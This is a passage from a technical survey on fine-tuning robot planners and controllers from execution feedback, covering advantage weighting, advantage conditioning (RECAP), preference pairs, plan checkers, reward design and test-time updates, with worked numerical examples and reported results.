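Developers have to estimate advantages, usually with a learned value model, and then choose separately how to use the estimates. *OGPO* (2026) states that, for robot controllers, the update only needs to make high-advantage actions more likely and low-advantage actions less likely. Supervised training can do this by weighting the examples, adding the advantage to the model's input, or comparing pairs of plans.

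### Weighting examples by their advantage

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) keeps the supervised loss but multiplies each example by a weight:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

With unlimited data and a model that fits it exactly, the new planner is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(A(x,y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)\,\exp(A(x,y')/\beta)}$$

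This planner has the highest expected advantage after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the old planner. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so a small β allows large changes.

Suppose two plans are equally likely and have advantages of +1 and −1. At β = 1, their weights are *e* ≈ 2.72 and 1/*e* ≈ 0.37, so the better plan's new share is 2.72/3.09, or 88%.

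| β | Weight of the better plan | Weight of the worse plan | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 73% and 27% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 88% and 12% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.14 | 98% and 2% |

Only the ratio of advantage to β matters, so the two dishwasher plans also move to 88% and 12% if β is 0.3. One round of filtering moved them to 75% and 25%.

With a small β, errors in the estimates distort the weights more. If the value model overrates a plan by 1, the plan's weight is 2.7 times too large at β = 1, 7.4 times at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. A few overrated examples can then dominate the training set.

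The gain over filtering also depends on how developers estimate the advantage. Suppose they subtract *V* from each rollout's own result, so that every success has an advantage of +0.4 and every failure −0.6. A lucky success with the worse dishwasher plan then gets the same weight as a success with the better one. At β = 0.3, the better plan's share rises only to 74%, and no value of β takes it above the 75% from filtering. To improve on filtering, developers need to base the weight on how well a plan works on average.

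For flow-matching models, which lack the log-probability in this loss, *VLAW* (2026) applies the weights to the flow-matching loss instead.

### Adding the advantage to the input

Developers can also keep every example at full weight and add a marker to the input that records how good the choice was. If the planner picked up the cup while the dishwasher was closed, the example still has "pick up the cup" as its desired output, but its input now contains "negative". When the robot is at work, the software always supplies "positive". The loss is

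$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, I)\right], \qquad I = \begin{cases}\text{positive} & \text{if } A(x,y) > \varepsilon\\ \text{negative} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ε is a threshold that the developer chooses.

In theory, a model given the label "positive" produces plans in the same proportions as they occur among the positive examples, and filtering out the negative examples before training would give the same result. In practice, the model also learns from the negative examples what scenes look like and which steps go with which objects. Amin and colleagues chose this approach partly because models generalise best from large amounts of data.

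If the marker is missing from some of the training examples, the model also learns to plan without it. Developers can then exaggerate the marker's effect at run time, a technique known as classifier-free guidance:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x, \text{positive})}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)^{w}$$

If "positive" means only that the rollout succeeded, the better dishwasher plan has a 75% probability at *w* = 1 and 90% at *w* = 2. Filtering needed a second round of rollouts to reach 90%. However, this definition also teaches the planner to repeat plans that succeeded by luck.

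A yes-or-no marker doesn't record how good each action was. A numerical advantage does, but *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) explains that it causes other problems. A model given the number 2 learns to produce actions with an advantage of 2, so it avoids better actions as well as worse ones. If the developer enters a number far above any in the training data, the output may be poor.

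The model may also learn to ignore the number it is conditioned on. On 20 benchmark tasks, Zhou and Levine changed the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile. This changed a plain conditioned model's actions less than half as much as changing the random starting point did. During training, random advantage values produced nearly the same updates as the correct ones, so training did little to make the model use the advantage.

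Their solution compares the model's outputs for a high request *h* and a low request *l*:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x, h)}{\pi(y \mid x, l)}\right)^{w}$$

If the errors in the advantage labels follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the ratio grows exponentially with the true advantage. With *w* = σ²/(β(*h* − *l*)), the result is exactly the AWR distribution, so better actions always become more likely. Zhou and Levine also train the conditioned part as a correction to an unconditioned model, which makes the output depend more on the advantage. They add sampled actions, labeled with estimated advantages, to the training data. The method beat earlier ones on 26 long tasks with sparse rewards. All of these tests concerned motion. A planner that chooses among a few dozen skills may respond more readily to a marker.

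### Training on pairs of better and worse plans

Ranking two plans can be easier than scoring either. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of a better output *y*⁺ and a worse output *y*⁻ for the same situation:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

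The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is usually the planner before training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the better plan gains probability relative to the worse one. Suppose the rankings are noisy, and the probability that one plan beats another is σ applied to the difference in their rewards, so a plan with a reward 2 points higher wins 88% of comparisons. DPO then has the same solution as AWR. But if one plan wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the other plan's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β.

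The loss depends only on the difference between the two plans, so training can make both less likely. It could lower the better plan from 50% to 30% and the worse one from 50% to 1%, and the remaining 69% would go to plans that nobody has compared. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that make implausible movements unlike either action in the pair. It adds a penalty for changing either action's probability too much and a supervised term that keeps the better action likely.

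To make the pairs, an operator stops the robot when it is about to fail and rewinds it to just before the mistake. The headset shows the earlier camera image so that the operator can restore the scene and then demonstrate the correct motion. Each pair ranks this correction above the abandoned motion. On four two-armed tasks, including inserting a USB plug, this method had a higher success rate than four alternatives, one of which used a marker like that of π\*0.6. All the methods used the same data collection process, which is built around human corrections, so the comparison probably favours the method designed for such data.

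A task planner's log can supply similar pairs with little extra work if it records both the planner's choice and the step an operator replaced it with. Two rollouts from different scenes do not form a usable pair, because the scene may explain the difference in outcome. *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (2025) collects pairs for a language-model planner by trying several actions at each step and building a tree of the results. This is practical in a simulator, which can return exactly to an earlier state.

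### RECAP

RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), the method used to train π\*0.6, is the most thoroughly tested version of advantage conditioning on physical robots. Amin and colleagues published it in November 2025 and presented a revised version at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

They first train a value function and a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. They then fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of the target task, with the marker always set to positive. After that, each round has these steps:

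1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each episode as a success or a failure. In some episodes, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A script turns the labels into rewards. Each time step costs 1 point, a successful ending costs nothing more, and a failed ending costs a large extra penalty.
3. The value function trains on all the data for the task. From the camera images and the instruction, it predicts the sum of the remaining rewards. In a successful episode, this sum is minus the number of steps left.
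4. The script computes an advantage for each action from the predictions before and after it.
5. Each action gets the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get "positive".
6. The VLA trains on all of the data, with the marker left out 30% of the time.
7. The new VLA goes onto the robot, with the marker set to positive.

In formal terms, the reward for an episode that ends at time *T* is

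$$r_t = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the episode succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and it failed}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the advantage of an action compares the value now with the value *N* steps later:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where *o<sub>t</sub>* is what the robot observes at time *t*. Amin and colleagues use *N* = 50, which is one second at the robot's 50 commands per second. Suppose the value function predicts 60 more seconds until success, and a second later it predicts 57. The robot spent one second and came three seconds closer to the goal, so the advantage is +2 seconds. If the prediction instead rises to 62, the advantage is −3.

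This can identify the step that caused a failure. For example, a robot that grasps an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle will struggle to insert it later. If the value function can detect the bad grasp from the images, its prediction drops at the grasp rather than at the failed insertion. The time penalty also separates fast successes from slow ones.

Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold for "positive" so that about 40% of the actions in the new rollouts pass. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they let only about 10% pass. Human corrections skip this test and count as positive even when they are slow, because the researchers assume that experts correct mistakes well. They acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best action and that taking over disrupts the motion.

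Each round takes about 200 hours (range 20 to 520) on an H100, a data-centre chip. Both models restart from their pre-trained versions each round, which prevents them from drifting over several rounds.

### RECAP's results

Amin and colleagues measured success and throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. The table compares their results with those of the model after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

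| Task | Robot data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | two rounds of 300 autonomous episodes | throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Folding diverse laundry | 450 autonomous episodes, 287 with corrections | throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 414 autonomous episodes, 429 with corrections | throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
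| Assembling boxes | two rounds of 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with corrections | throughput fell in the first round, then doubled in the second |

Success was above 90% on every task except diverse laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Most remaining failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time. In a separate demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

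In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 rollouts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to autonomous practice alone, but the appendix to the 2025 version also lists 658 episodes with human corrections for this experiment.

RECAP was compared with AWR and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model. All three used the same robot data from the T-shirts and shorts task. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower motion. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each update, and with that limit it improved little. Neither did much better than fine-tuning on demonstrations.

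The result supports conditioning for this kind of robot data, but it is weaker evidence about the update rules. RECAP started from a model pre-trained with the advantage marker, while AWR and PPO started from one pre-trained without it. PPO is also designed for fresh rollouts after every few updates, which Amin and colleagues could not collect on physical robots. The comparison also covered only one task.

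Other researchers have since tested RECAP. In *SimPT* (2026), it raised success in simulation from 66.6% to 76.5%. According to the paper, the value function can memorise how rollouts ended because it labels the same ones it trained on, and its advantages then partly reflect chance. With refined labels, made partly by smoothing the value predictions over time, a physical robot plugged in an Ethernet cable in 24 of 25 trials, against 18 with standard RECAP. In simulation, the average gain from the refinement was smaller, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.4 points.

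### Why RECAP does not improve the choice of subtask

π\*0.6 also does some planning. Before it generates motion, it writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup". The text sequence has the following order:

instruction and images → subtask → advantage marker → motion

The model writes each part based on what comes before it. Its probability for a subtask *z* and a motion *a* is therefore

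$$\pi(z, a \mid x, I) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, z, I)$$

The marker *I* appears only in the second factor. If the model writes "pick up the cup" while the dishwasher is closed, asking for a positive advantage may improve the grasp, but it doesn't make "open the dishwasher" more likely. RECAP's results are therefore evidence about learning motion from outcomes, even though the tasks have many steps.

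A developer could put the marker before the subtask, but the one-second advantage would probably be a poor label for it. Picking up the cup can look like progress for the first second, and the problem may appear only when the robot reaches the closed dishwasher. The advantage should cover at least the whole subtask, and often the next one too. It would then also include the controller's mistakes over that period, so developers would need more rollouts to average them out.

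### Scoring sequences of subgoals

*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents VINE, a system whose planner learns from both successes and failures, while its controller learns only from successes.

VINE describes each state in text, as a list of objects, their positions in the image and the relations between them. A subgoal such as "push the box aside" leads from one state to the next. The planner proposes several subgoals, predicts the state that each would produce, and repeats this from the new states, which gives a tree of possible plans. A value function estimates the chance that the robot will reach the goal from each state before it fails. Its training target is

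$$\text{target} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the task succeeded}\\ 0 & \text{if it failed}\\ \gamma\,V(\text{next state}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where γ is slightly below 1. The search expands the most promising branches and returns the plan that leads to the best-scoring state. Failures are essential here, because a value function that had seen only successes could predict success everywhere.

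In one simulated task, the robot plugs two or three chargers into a power strip. Human operators controlled the robot for 450 demonstrations covering the possible orders, and 218 of the demonstrations failed. With three chargers, the order small, round, rectangular worked 96% of the time, while plugging in the rectangular charger early worked at most 18% of the time. In the other task, the robot puts a can in a drawer that already contains an object. Pushing that object aside always worked if it was a box, but only 45% of the time if it was another can.

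| System | Failure data | Plug insertion | Drawer packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0</sub>, an earlier VLA, with no separate planner | none | 48% | 68% |
| π<sub>0</sub> conditioned on reward | in training | 30% | 51% |
| GPT-4o as planner, with VINE's controller | in the prompt | 49% | 68% |
| VINE, plans scored by the model's confidence | none | 50% | 66% |
| VINE, plans scored by predicted success | in training | 61% | 75% |

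With unfamiliar objects or arrangements, using predicted success instead of confidence raised the result from 29% to 42% for plugs and from 53% to 68% for drawers. On a physical robot, VINE put unfamiliar sponges into a cabinet in 65% of trials, compared with 55% for π<sub>0</sub>. For unfamiliar towels, the rates were 55% for VINE and 30% for π<sub>0</sub>.

Conditioning π<sub>0</sub> on reward made it worse, unlike in RECAP. One likely reason is that RECAP labels each action separately, while a reward for the whole episode marks every motion in a failed attempt as bad, even when the only mistake was the order of the plugs.

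VINE's success rates come from human operators, and a plan that is easy for a person may be hard for the controller. The operators also deliberately tried every strategy, whereas a robot's log mostly contains plans its planner already prefers. In the one test with the robot's own rollouts, training on 600 attempts at four simple tasks raised average success only from 38.9% to 40.6%. Those tasks offered little choice between plans, so the planner had little to learn.

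The search takes 24 to 33 seconds before the robot starts, depending on how many subgoals the planner considers at each step. Success with unfamiliar plugs rose from 29% with one candidate to 44% with four, then fell to 40% with five. Park and colleagues intend the value function to be cautious, and in their appendix they call for an expectile below 0.5. In their main text, however, they set it to 0.7, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates.

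### When policy gradients are preferable

Weighted training gives every example a positive weight, so it never directly lowers the probability of a bad plan. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) points out that poor actions only get less emphasis. Suppose all the rollouts from one scene contain the same bad plan, with an advantage of −1. At β = 1, each rollout has a weight of 0.37, so training still makes the plan more likely in that scene. A policy gradient makes it less likely, because the negative advantage reverses the direction of the update.

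PPO keeps these negative updates under control by comparing the plan's new probability with its old one, ρ = π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)/π<sub>old</sub>(*y* | *x*). It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. Once a bad plan's probability has fallen by the fraction ε, that example stops pushing it down further. The planner then needs new rollouts before it can safely make another large change.

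Policy gradients are a good choice when rollouts are easy to collect and the success judge is reliable, as in a simulator with well-tested checks. They suit language-model planners better than flow-matching motion models, but the difference is shrinking because several policy-gradient methods for flow matching have appeared since π\*0.6. Frequent new rollouts also let the planner test plans that become more common during training. Weighting and conditioning on a fixed dataset, like filtering, can only shift probability among actions that the model already produces. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning laundry-folding system that combines weighting and conditioning, acknowledges this limit.

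Supervised updates are usually a better choice than policy gradients when the data consists of a few hundred rollouts from a physical robot, including human corrections and data from older models. Developers can also train the planner in simulation with policy gradients, then adapt it to the physical robot with supervised updates. If the robot then keeps failing in the same way and the log contains no good alternative, a human correction will probably help more than a different loss function.

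## Fine-tuning language-model planners on execution feedback

Most tests of weighting and conditioning used models that produce motion. Planners that write text have a practical advantage because a program can check their plans before any robot moves.

### What the model trains on

A training example consists of a prompt and a response. The model reads both, but the loss usually covers only the response. For the table-clearing robot, an example could look like this:

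| Part | Content | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Task and skills | "Clear the table", with the list of available skills | no |
| Scene | cup and napkin on the table, dishwasher closed, gripper empty | no |
| Reasoning | "A full gripper can't open the door, so the door comes first." | optional |
| Plan | "Open the dishwasher. Pick up the cup. …" | yes |

With *x* as the prompt and *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>n</sub>* as the tokens of the response (words or parts of words), training minimises

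$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the planner starts with "Open" half the time and with "Pick" the other half. After "Open", the words "the" and "dishwasher" are nearly certain, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. The loss for "Open the dishwasher" is 0.69 + 0.01 + 0.02, so almost all the training signal comes from the one word that decides between the two steps.

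Developers also choose whether to train on reasoning. *Self-CriTeach* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on both the plan and an explanation of it. The main models compared in the paper wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per plan on average, but the plan itself needs only a few hundred, so most of the loss comes from the explanation. Training on explanations seems to help with new tasks. A version trained on symbolic plans without explanations solved 84% of one familiar kind of block puzzle, compared with 75% for the full system. On an unfamiliar laboratory task, however, it solved 16%, compared with 24% for the untrained model and 45% for the full system.

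If a log alternates between steps and their results, the results belong in the input, because a planner trained to write them may invent a result instead of waiting for the real one. A planner may also write its final plan before a tool returns its result. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NSDL*, prevented this by stopping their model's output after each tool call. Without the stop, the model often finished its plan too early, and average accuracy on their benchmark fell from 47% to 34%.

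### Plan checkers, simulators and physical robots

A symbolic plan checker starts from a description of the initial state, tests each step's preconditions and applies its effects, then tests whether the goal holds. VAL is a widely used checker for plans written in PDDL. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's verdict as a reward for reinforcement learning, while *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) uses supervised training on plans that a checker accepted. The second paper proposes, as future work, retraining regularly on newly accepted plans from deployment.

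A checker can judge a plan reliably only if the scene and the goal are described accurately. In Tan and colleagues' system, a vision-language model drafts a plan for a team of robots from an image, and a fixed program adds missing steps and works out the timing. On 560 test tasks, the checker rejected only one plan. When the researchers replayed the plans from the true starting state, another 109 contained an impossible step, 143 missed the goal and 18 were too long. Half of the impossible plans called for taking an object out of a closed cabinet. The model also overlooked 230 goals that still needed action, and in 91% of these cases it had never listed the goal.

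A simulator can test physical conditions that symbolic descriptions leave out, such as whether a box fits into a cupboard. Simulated outcomes can also be used to rank plans. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent carries out a language model's list of subtasks, and the outcomes determine which plans are treated as better or worse in DPO training. But a simulator cannot reveal problems that its designers omitted. In Housekeep, a simulated household benchmark, the robot picks up an object with a single "grab" command, so a planner trained there cannot learn which objects are hard to grasp.

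"Pick up the egg" can therefore pass a checker and a simulator and still fail on a robot. *A Pragmatist Robot* (Qu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot cracked an egg by picking it up, then switched to pushing eggs. It also lifted a bowl with an apple inside, and the apple fell out.

| Source | Cost of a verdict | Typical blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Plan checker | very little computing, once someone has written the action descriptions | misread scenes, unlisted goals, steps the controller cannot perform |
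| Simulator | more computing, plus the work of building scenes and success checks | fragile objects, sensor errors, simplified grasping |
| Physical robot | robot time, resets and possible damage | situations the robot has not met, and often the cause of a failure |

Much planner training uses the first two sources because they require fewer resources. A sensible order is to filter plans with a checker, run the remaining plans in a simulator, and reserve most robot time for plans that pass both. The developer must also try some plans on the robot that the simulator rejected, to find out where the simulator is too strict.

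### Early self-training for a household planner

In *LLM-Personalize*, Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of the training loop on a household planner, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They used reinforced self-training, a form of filtered self-training first applied to machine translation. The planner had to find misplaced objects in Housekeep and put them where people had said they belonged.

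The researchers first trained the planner on demonstrations from a program that had access to these preferences. Each demonstrated plan was for either exploring the rooms or moving one object. The planner learned to write plans of the same kind, which were easier to label than longer plans that might contain both good and bad placements. The planner then practised on 20 tasks per scene, and the researchers kept the plans with a positive reward.

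The table shows success on new tasks in the same scenes. Moving a correctly placed object to a wrong place counts against the robot, so the score can be negative.

| Scene | Before training | After demonstrations | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4% | 18% | 26% | 30% |
| 2 | −10% | 13% | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | −4% | 24% | 41% | 43% |
| 4 | −30% | 26% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | −12% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

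Demonstrations raised the success rate by about 32 percentage points on average, and two rounds of self-training added another 10. In scene 4, self-training raised success on the training tasks from 11% to 29% but lowered it on new tasks. This could be overfitting, but each scene had only five test tasks and the standard errors were 4 to 9 points.

The rewards here came from people's stored preferences. From these rewards, the planner learned where a household wants its pans, which no plan checker could work out from action descriptions alone. The results provide little evidence about adapting to a robot's physical limits.

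### Self-CriTeach

In Self-CriTeach, a language model writes the action descriptions itself, and these supply both the training plans and the rewards. The process has four stages:

1. The base model, Qwen3-4B, receives a demonstration of a robot task and writes a PDDL domain. A search program tests the domain on sample problems, and the model repairs the errors that come back.
2. The search program solves many new problems in this domain. Its plans can be up to 60 steps long.
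3. The base model explains each plan, including why it rejected other possible steps. Supervised training uses about 5,800 of these examples.
4. In reinforcement learning, the domain scores the model's own plans. After each step, the reward is the share of goal conditions that hold, and a step whose preconditions are false adds a penalty.

If the goal is "cup in the dishwasher, napkin in the bin", the reward is 0.5 once the cup is in place. The training algorithm separately limits the average penalty for impossible steps, so progress toward the goal cannot simply offset it.

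The base model solved 26% of 1,400 test problems. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 31%, supervised training alone to 43%, and both together to 46%. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training also improved the plans that failed. A score for how close a plan gets to the goal before its first invalid step rose from 0.67 to 0.76.

The main weakness is that the plans and rewards contain the same mistakes. If the model omits "the door must be open" from the domain, the search program will produce plans that leave the dishwasher closed, and the reward will score them as correct. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by validating plans in simulation. They did not train on the outcomes of physical rollouts, and they name learning during real execution as future work.

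They did test the finished planner on a robot arm, comparing it with a search program that planned from the same scene description. When a VLM produced the description, the trained planner succeeded in 70% of room-tidying trials and 60% of laboratory trials, compared with 40% and 20% for the search program. With a more reliable source for the description, the gap narrowed: the trained planner succeeded in 80% of room-tidying trials and 90% of laboratory trials, and the search program in 70% of each. There were only ten trials per task, but the results suggest that a trained planner can sometimes succeed despite a wrong or missing fact that makes a search program fail.

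### RoboGPT-R1

In *RoboGPT-R1*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small VLM with 3 billion parameters in two stages. They first used supervised training on plans generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for tasks from the EB-ALFRED household benchmark, then reinforcement learning on a larger dataset that included related tasks from outside that benchmark.

The reward in the second stage does not come from execution. It mostly measures how much of a reference plan appears in the model's plan in the right order:

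$$R_{\text{LCS}} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the reference plan}}$$

A smaller part of the reward depends on the output's format. The model generates a group of plans for the same prompt, and each plan's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs no value model.

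Overlap with a reference plan can be a misleading measure of whether a plan works. Suppose the reference is the five-step plan that opens the dishwasher, loads the cup and then throws away the napkin. A plan that throws away the napkin first works just as well but scores only 0.6, because three of its five steps remain in the reference order. A plan that omits opening the dishwasher scores 0.8 but fails. If the model generates the reference plan once, the failing plan once and the napkin-first plan twice, their advantages are about +1.5, +0.3 and −0.9, respectively. Training would then make the failing plan more likely and the napkin-first plan less likely.

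Even so, the reward worked well on the benchmark, where success does depend on executing the plan in simulation:

| Training | All tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 0% |
| Supervised | 42.0% | 26% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning on the same data | 44.3% | 32% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning on the larger dataset | 55.3% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning on the same data added only about two points. Reinforcement learning on the larger dataset added another 11, though supervised training on that dataset alone reached 6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that only reinforcement learning could make use of the additional tasks. But they did not test a second supervised stage on the larger dataset after the first, so part of the gain might come from the order of the data. The choice of reward also mattered. Training on the larger dataset with a reward that compared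 plans strictly step by step reached only 43.7%.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

Tan and colleagues also report results before and after reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to compare three systems:

| System and test | After supervised training | With reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|
| Self-CriTeach, all tasks | 43% | 46% |
| RoboGPT-R1, same data | 42% | 44% |
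| RoboGPT-R1, larger dataset | 42% | 55% |
| NSDL, VIKI-L2 benchmark, new task types | 97% | 97% |
| NSDL, LOCUS-Bench | 52% | 56% |

Supervised training accounts for most of the improvement in all three. After it, NSDL had almost no room left to improve on VIKI-L2. On LOCUS-Bench, most of NSDL's gain came from goals that the model had previously failed to list, but the same training made the smaller, 3-billion-parameter versions worse. The second stage also takes a lot of compute. For RoboGPT-R1, reinforcement learning took 25 hours on four chips, about eight times as many chip-hours as supervised training, which took 1.5 hours on eight.

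These supervised stages used examples from search programs, reference plans or a stronger model, not the planner's own outcomes. These results therefore don't show that filtered self-training would do equally well.

### Updating the planner during deployment

*Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents Reflective Test-Time Planning, a method that changes the planner's parameters while the robot is working. It uses three copies of one model: a planner, an evaluator that scores steps before execution, and another that scores them afterwards.

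The planner proposes several next steps, and the robot executes the one with the highest predicted score. When the robot leaves a room, keeps failing or fills its working memory, the second evaluator reviews the earlier steps and can change a verdict. For example, placing a small box in a cupboard may look like a success until the large box no longer fits.

The revised score *s*, from 0 to 100, becomes a reward between −1 and 1, and the planner's loss for a step *a* is

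$$r = \frac{2s}{100} - 1, \qquad L = -r \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

where the sum runs over the words of the step. A step that scores 80 has a reward of 0.6 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 20 has a reward of −0.6 and becomes less likely. At the same time, the first evaluator learns to predict the revised comments through ordinary supervised training.

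On simulated household tasks, the variants had these average success rates:

| Variant | Success |
|---|---|
| No scoring before execution and no updates | 10.4% |
| Scoring before execution, no updates | 12.5% |
| Only the planner learns | 12.2% |
| Only the evaluator learns | 22.2% |
| Both learn | 33.7% |

Supervised training of the evaluator alone thus helped more than policy-gradient training of the planner alone. Updating the planner may help little if an outdated evaluator keeps picking the wrong step from the planner's proposals. The timing of the scores also mattered, as training on immediate scores after every step reached only 15.6% and cost about four times as much.

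Tripling the dataset for supervised training before deployment raised the success rate of the model without reflection from 10.4% to 15.9%, but lowered that of the full method from 33.6% to 20.7%. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which made the later updates unstable.

On a physical arm that placed objects in a cupboard, the full method got 40.6% of the objects into some compartment, compared with 13.1% without reflection. Only 13.4% ended up in the correct compartment. Both figures for the full method were higher in simulation, at 60.2% and 25.3%. The rewards also depend on a model's evaluation of each step, so a persistent error by the second evaluator would alter the planner's parameters during the task, before anyone could review it.

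### Keeping the lessons in text

Like FISRF, which stores comments on past attempts, Qu and colleagues' PragmaBot stores lessons as text instead of retraining. It uses GPT-4o to choose steps, judge their outcomes and reflect on failures. During a task, the prompt contains the earlier steps and their results. After a success, the model summarises what worked, and PragmaBot retrieves the summary for similar tasks.

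On four physical tasks with two attempts each, the record of earlier steps raised success from 35% to 84%. In a separate test on 12 tasks, the robot had one attempt per trial and a memory of 100 summaries. Success averaged 80%, compared with 22% for another system without such a memory. On the eight tasks the robot had not practised, success was 75%, compared with 24% for the other system. These new tasks closely resembled the old ones (a screw replaced a small sweet, for example), and each had only five to ten trials.

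Storing a lesson doesn't guarantee a better plan. Of the 19 failures in 91 trials, eight came from execution and four happened because the software failed to retrieve the relevant summary. In most of the other seven, the model was given the right summary but didn't use it or gave it too little weight. Adding more summaries to the prompt can also lower accuracy. In a test of the first planned step, accuracy was 89% with retrieved summaries and 74% with all 100, which made the text prompt 7.5 times longer.

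Du, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From VLM Planners to Robotic Agents*, revise the planner's harness, meaning the software and instructions around the planner. Their system, SERA, leaves the planner (GPT-5.6) and the controller unchanged. One agent diagnoses failed rollouts, another proposes changes, and a third component tests them in new rollouts. The changes include a note that the robot's left is the right side of the camera image, and a rule that the robot has picked up a peg only if the peg moves with the gripper.

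On 800 simulated episodes of the memory benchmark RoboMME, the revisions raised success from 44.4% to 51.4%. Chen, Fang and Liu's system, with the newer GPT-6 Astra as its planner, reached 79% on the same benchmark. The two systems differ in other ways, but a better base model may raise success more than a better harness does. On the physical robot, Du and colleagues reviewed every proposed correction by hand to avoid damage and adopted corrections for two of the four tasks.

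### Choosing between text and parameters

Lessons in text are easier to inspect than fine-tuned parameters. A person can read SERA's note about left and right and reject it before the robot moves, but nobody can read a change to billions of parameters, so developers have to test the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Still, reading a note only tells a person what the planner received, and the planner may not follow it, as happened in PragmaBot's failures.

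Lessons stored as text are also easier to undo. Developers can delete one bad lesson and keep the rest, whereas going back to an older model also removes everything useful learned since. Adapters are a compromise because they store an update in a small, separate set of parameters that developers can remove as a unit. In Hong and colleagues' simulated cupboard task, an adapter worked about as well as updating all the base parameters, with 60.2% of objects placed compared with 57.4%.

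Neither approach reliably transfers to very different tasks. PragmaBot's lessons helped when a new scene had the same underlying problem as an old one. Self-CriTeach gained an average of 24 points on the kinds of tasks in its training data and 14 points on new kinds. RoboGPT-R1 gained 54 points on the benchmark it had trained for but only seven on another, where it reached 22% and much larger models without this training reached about 50%. Another advantage of text is that developers can give it to a new base model straight away, although they need to check that it still helps.

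If the robot works often, the computation and time needed to run the planner favour retraining. A small trained planner may fit on the robot's own computer, and it doesn't need to read the same lessons at every step. Liu and colleagues cut their prompts from over 9,000 tokens to under 6,000 by removing the worked examples. SERA's planner, in contrast, took an average of 26.6 seconds per call in the recorded runs. Most of this delay probably comes from using a large reasoning model, so shortening the notes would not be enough to remove it.

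If a planner has failed only a few times, adding a note to its prompt is usually a better first step than retraining, because the note can be written from one example and checked by a person. Retraining makes more sense once the same lesson applies to a large share of tasks and the log contains many successful examples. Developers could then remove the notes from the logged prompts and train on the plans that worked, as Tao and colleagues did with hints for a motion model. PragmaBot and SERA already produce the necessary logs, but neither has a retraining stage.

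## Wrong labels and lucky outcomes

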